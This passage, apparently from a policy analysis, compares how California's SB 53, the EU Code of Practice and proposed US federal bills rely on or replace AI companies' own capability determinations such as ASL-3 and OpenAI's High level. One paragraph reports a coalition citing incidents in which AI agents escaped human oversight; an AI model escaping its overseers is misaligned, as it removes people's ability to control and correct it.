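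The EU case is harder to interpret. Between March and July 2025, the drafters dropped a minimum security level, which companies would presumably have welcomed, but they also made release conditional on a finding that the risks were acceptable.

The difference may partly reflect what legislators thought they could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that worried about overregulation and actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. A governor facing that opposition has some reason to prefer a disclosure law to one that lets the state overrule a company's judgement. This is an inference from the political climate, though, and neither Newsom nor Hochul gave this reason in the statements discussed above.

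Lobbying is more useful for explaining why the framework format succeeded. A law requiring frameworks added little cost for companies that already had them, such as Anthropic, which supported SB 53, and put pressure on competitors that had none. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to write the state laws into federal law also called for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

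Companies have been less keen on outside checks with consequences. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry pushback against the audits and data-sharing duties in a federal draft from June 2026. In October, Politico published a discussion draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). These episodes concerned federal bills and came about a year after SB 53, so they don't show what companies asked of California in 2025.

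### The same people on different documents

Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and one of the working groups that wrote the EU Code. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center also worked on the Code, and the Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) lists him as an interim lead for the report's 2026 edition. The Code contains no company determinations, yet people who helped write it went on to produce an assessment with a box about them. They clearly knew about the determinations and thought them important. This suggests that the documents differ because an assessment is supposed to describe what developers are doing, while a code of practice is supposed to tell them what to do.

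The dates weaken this inference considerably. The First Key Update came out three months after the Code, and the 2026 edition nearly seven months after it. By then three companies had made four determinations, whereas the Code's drafters had only one to consider. A single provisional decision is easier to overlook than several similar ones, so even in a scientific report of July 2025, Bengio and Privitera might have treated Opus 4 differently from how the later reports did. Bengio's authority also differed, since he had ultimate responsibility for the Second Key Update, according to its disclaimer, but shared responsibility for the Code with other chairs.

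The statement that the Code's chairs issued with the safety chapter allows a closer comparison, because the two documents have the same date and leading authors and differ only in type. Only the statement names models, which is good evidence that the chairs kept product names out of the Code because of the kind of document it was. But the statement doesn't mention ASL-3 either, so it isn't evidence that the chairs would have discussed Anthropic's determination in another kind of document.

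Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer led the writing of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and later helped write the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The two documents came out more than seven months apart, but both cite the Opus 4 determination and treat it in much the same way, as you'd expect if the type of document matters more than the date. However, other people wrote California's SB 53, so its omissions could reflect their priorities as well as drafting conventions.

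Contributors to the Second Key Update are also divided over how much the law should rely on companies, or have at least done different work on the question. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, co-wrote a defence of California's approach. Malcolm Murray, a member of the writing group, co-wrote the study that gave company frameworks low scores.

### Whether the law should adopt company determinations

A law could adopt a developer's determination in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the law makes a company keep the promises that its own decision triggers, as SB 53 does. In the strong sense, the legislature would take one company's level, such as OpenAI's High in biology, and impose it on every developer. Most of the published dispute concerns the weak sense.

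Its most developed defence comes from Ziosi, Singer, Clare and ten co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma, in which governments risk locking in policies that don't work if they act too early, and may expose society to serious harm if they wait. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, they would let companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims.

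Determinations suit that approach well because each one concerns a particular model that the company has tested, and comes with a date and a public account of at least some results. A legislature that tried to write its own threshold for help with biological weapons would have to devise the kind of tests that developers still find inconclusive after years of work. Stelling and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of company frameworks, argue that when one company commits to a specific measure, others find it harder to call that measure impractical.

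Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, have since joined organisations it covers. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Chen is at Cal OES, the California office that receives developers' reports. The report discloses these moves and states that both men finished their work on it beforehand. It also calls for California to build up its capacity for evaluations and get better information about serious incidents, so it doesn't treat SB 53 as sufficient.

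ARI (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute took the opposing view in a September 2026 letter to the Senate's leaders, writing that government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. They argued that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies follow their own commitments. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compared AI with social media, where in his view Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

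The coalition relies mainly on incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight, and on whistleblowers' accounts. These are a strong reason to doubt companies' safeguards but weaker evidence about capability determinations, because a company can classify a model correctly and still fail to contain it. ARI's position also leaves room for company findings, since ARI accepts in a separate set of principles that a variety of inputs should inform the standards, as long as the government has final authority to set and enforce them.

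The frameworks behind the determinations provide better evidence about them. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some commitments had weakened between versions with no clear justification.

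Vague thresholds are relevant to the complaint that the company controls the level, because the company decides what they mean just when a strict reading would be most expensive. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether the company judged honestly or chose the convenient reading. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies internally than for holding them to account.

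Defenders of "trust but verify" can reply that vagueness can be fixed. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and regulators could require that much. The study acknowledges that its scores have limits. The graders read documents but did not observe conduct, they checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The trial results support Anthropic's decision about Opus 4, and the company's score of 34% doesn't mean that the decision was wrong.

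For now, verification is a less convincing reply to the objection that nobody has validated the determinations. Officials need something definite to check a claim against, and the low scores show that they often lack it. Even the law's central penalty is uncertain. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53, which was the central question in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

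That dispute also shows why some worry that legal consequences will discourage companies from declaring that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by calling the model High.

So far the deterrent doesn't seem to have been decisive. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in both cybersecurity and biology in August 2026, six months after the complaint and while SB 53 was in force. One company's behaviour is weak evidence, though, and outsiders can't count the cases in which a developer quietly chose the lower level.

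Legislators can reduce a company's incentive to declare a low capability tier by attaching duties to something other than that declaration. The EU Code requires a company to justify the risk it accepts whichever tier its model is in, so the company gains less from choosing a low tier. New York's abandoned ban would have reduced the incentive further.

These objections apply less to a law that makes a company keep its own promises than to one that imposes the company's standard on every developer. It is hard to see why a company that has promised safeguards for models it rates High should be free to leave them out. But a legislature that copied High into law would hold every developer to a standard that one company wrote, still interprets, and applied differently to o3 and GPT-5.

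### Government determinations in the federal proposals

If companies can't be trusted with the decision, a government body could test the models and decide for itself. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals along these lines, none of them yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

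| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan; the July version with Rep. Jay Obernolte | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised in November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
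| Federal control over release | Power to block dangerous models | Approval needed before any release | Government safety standards, with power to block |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closest to the state laws. Under its July text, a large developer would publish a framework that identifies the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer" and explains how it assesses its models against them. The company would still make its own determination, but the bill provides for three kinds of outside check. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks. An independent auditor would report each year on whether the developer had complied with its framework. For the largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate.

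An annual audit might have caught the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, since an auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required. The adequacy assessment goes further, because the verifier could conclude that a company had set its threshold too high. Verifiers would have reason to be careful, because the government would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose verified models failed the bill's standard. The exception would be if the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

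That standard differs from every company level discussed here. The July text calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The ASL-3 threshold and the High level are based on what a model could help someone do and don't consider its benefits. A model could therefore pass despite a High rating, or in principle fail with a lower one, so the verifier would consider the company's level but could not decide on that basis alone.

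The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers help with cyber weapons when that help isn't publicly available. SB 53 leaves out most help to human attackers, so the federal definition would cover more of what OpenAI counts as High in cybersecurity.

The government could issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of her revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, so details from July may have changed. One important change evidently concerns state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing certain new duties on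 frontier developers, but Hashim and colleagues write that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

The other two proposals would take more of the decision away from companies. MONITOR would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration was already doing. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The announcement of the outline from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), quoted her complaint that "the companies write their own rules".

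FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE are not known to refer to any particular company's level. The framework provisions in the July FRONTIER text rely on developers' thresholds but do not mention ASL-3, High or Google DeepMind's critical levels. Hashim and colleagues mention no company level when describing MONITOR or SAFE. A regulator that sets its own standards would have little need to refer to one, though it might well consult the companies' work when writing those standards.

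Moving the decision to government would solve some of the problems described above. One body could apply the same threshold to every developer, which would allow a comparison between models like Opus 4 and GPT-5, and it would have no product to sell. But the scientific uncertainty would remain. A federal evaluator reviewing Anthropic's results in May 2025 would have had the same small trial and mixed virology scores, and probably could not have ruled out the capability either. The law would still need to specify what happens in that case.

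Speed is another difficulty. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. In 2025, three companies went from no positive CBRN determinations to four in eleven weeks. The White House has meanwhile acted without new legislation through its SI Force, which gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.
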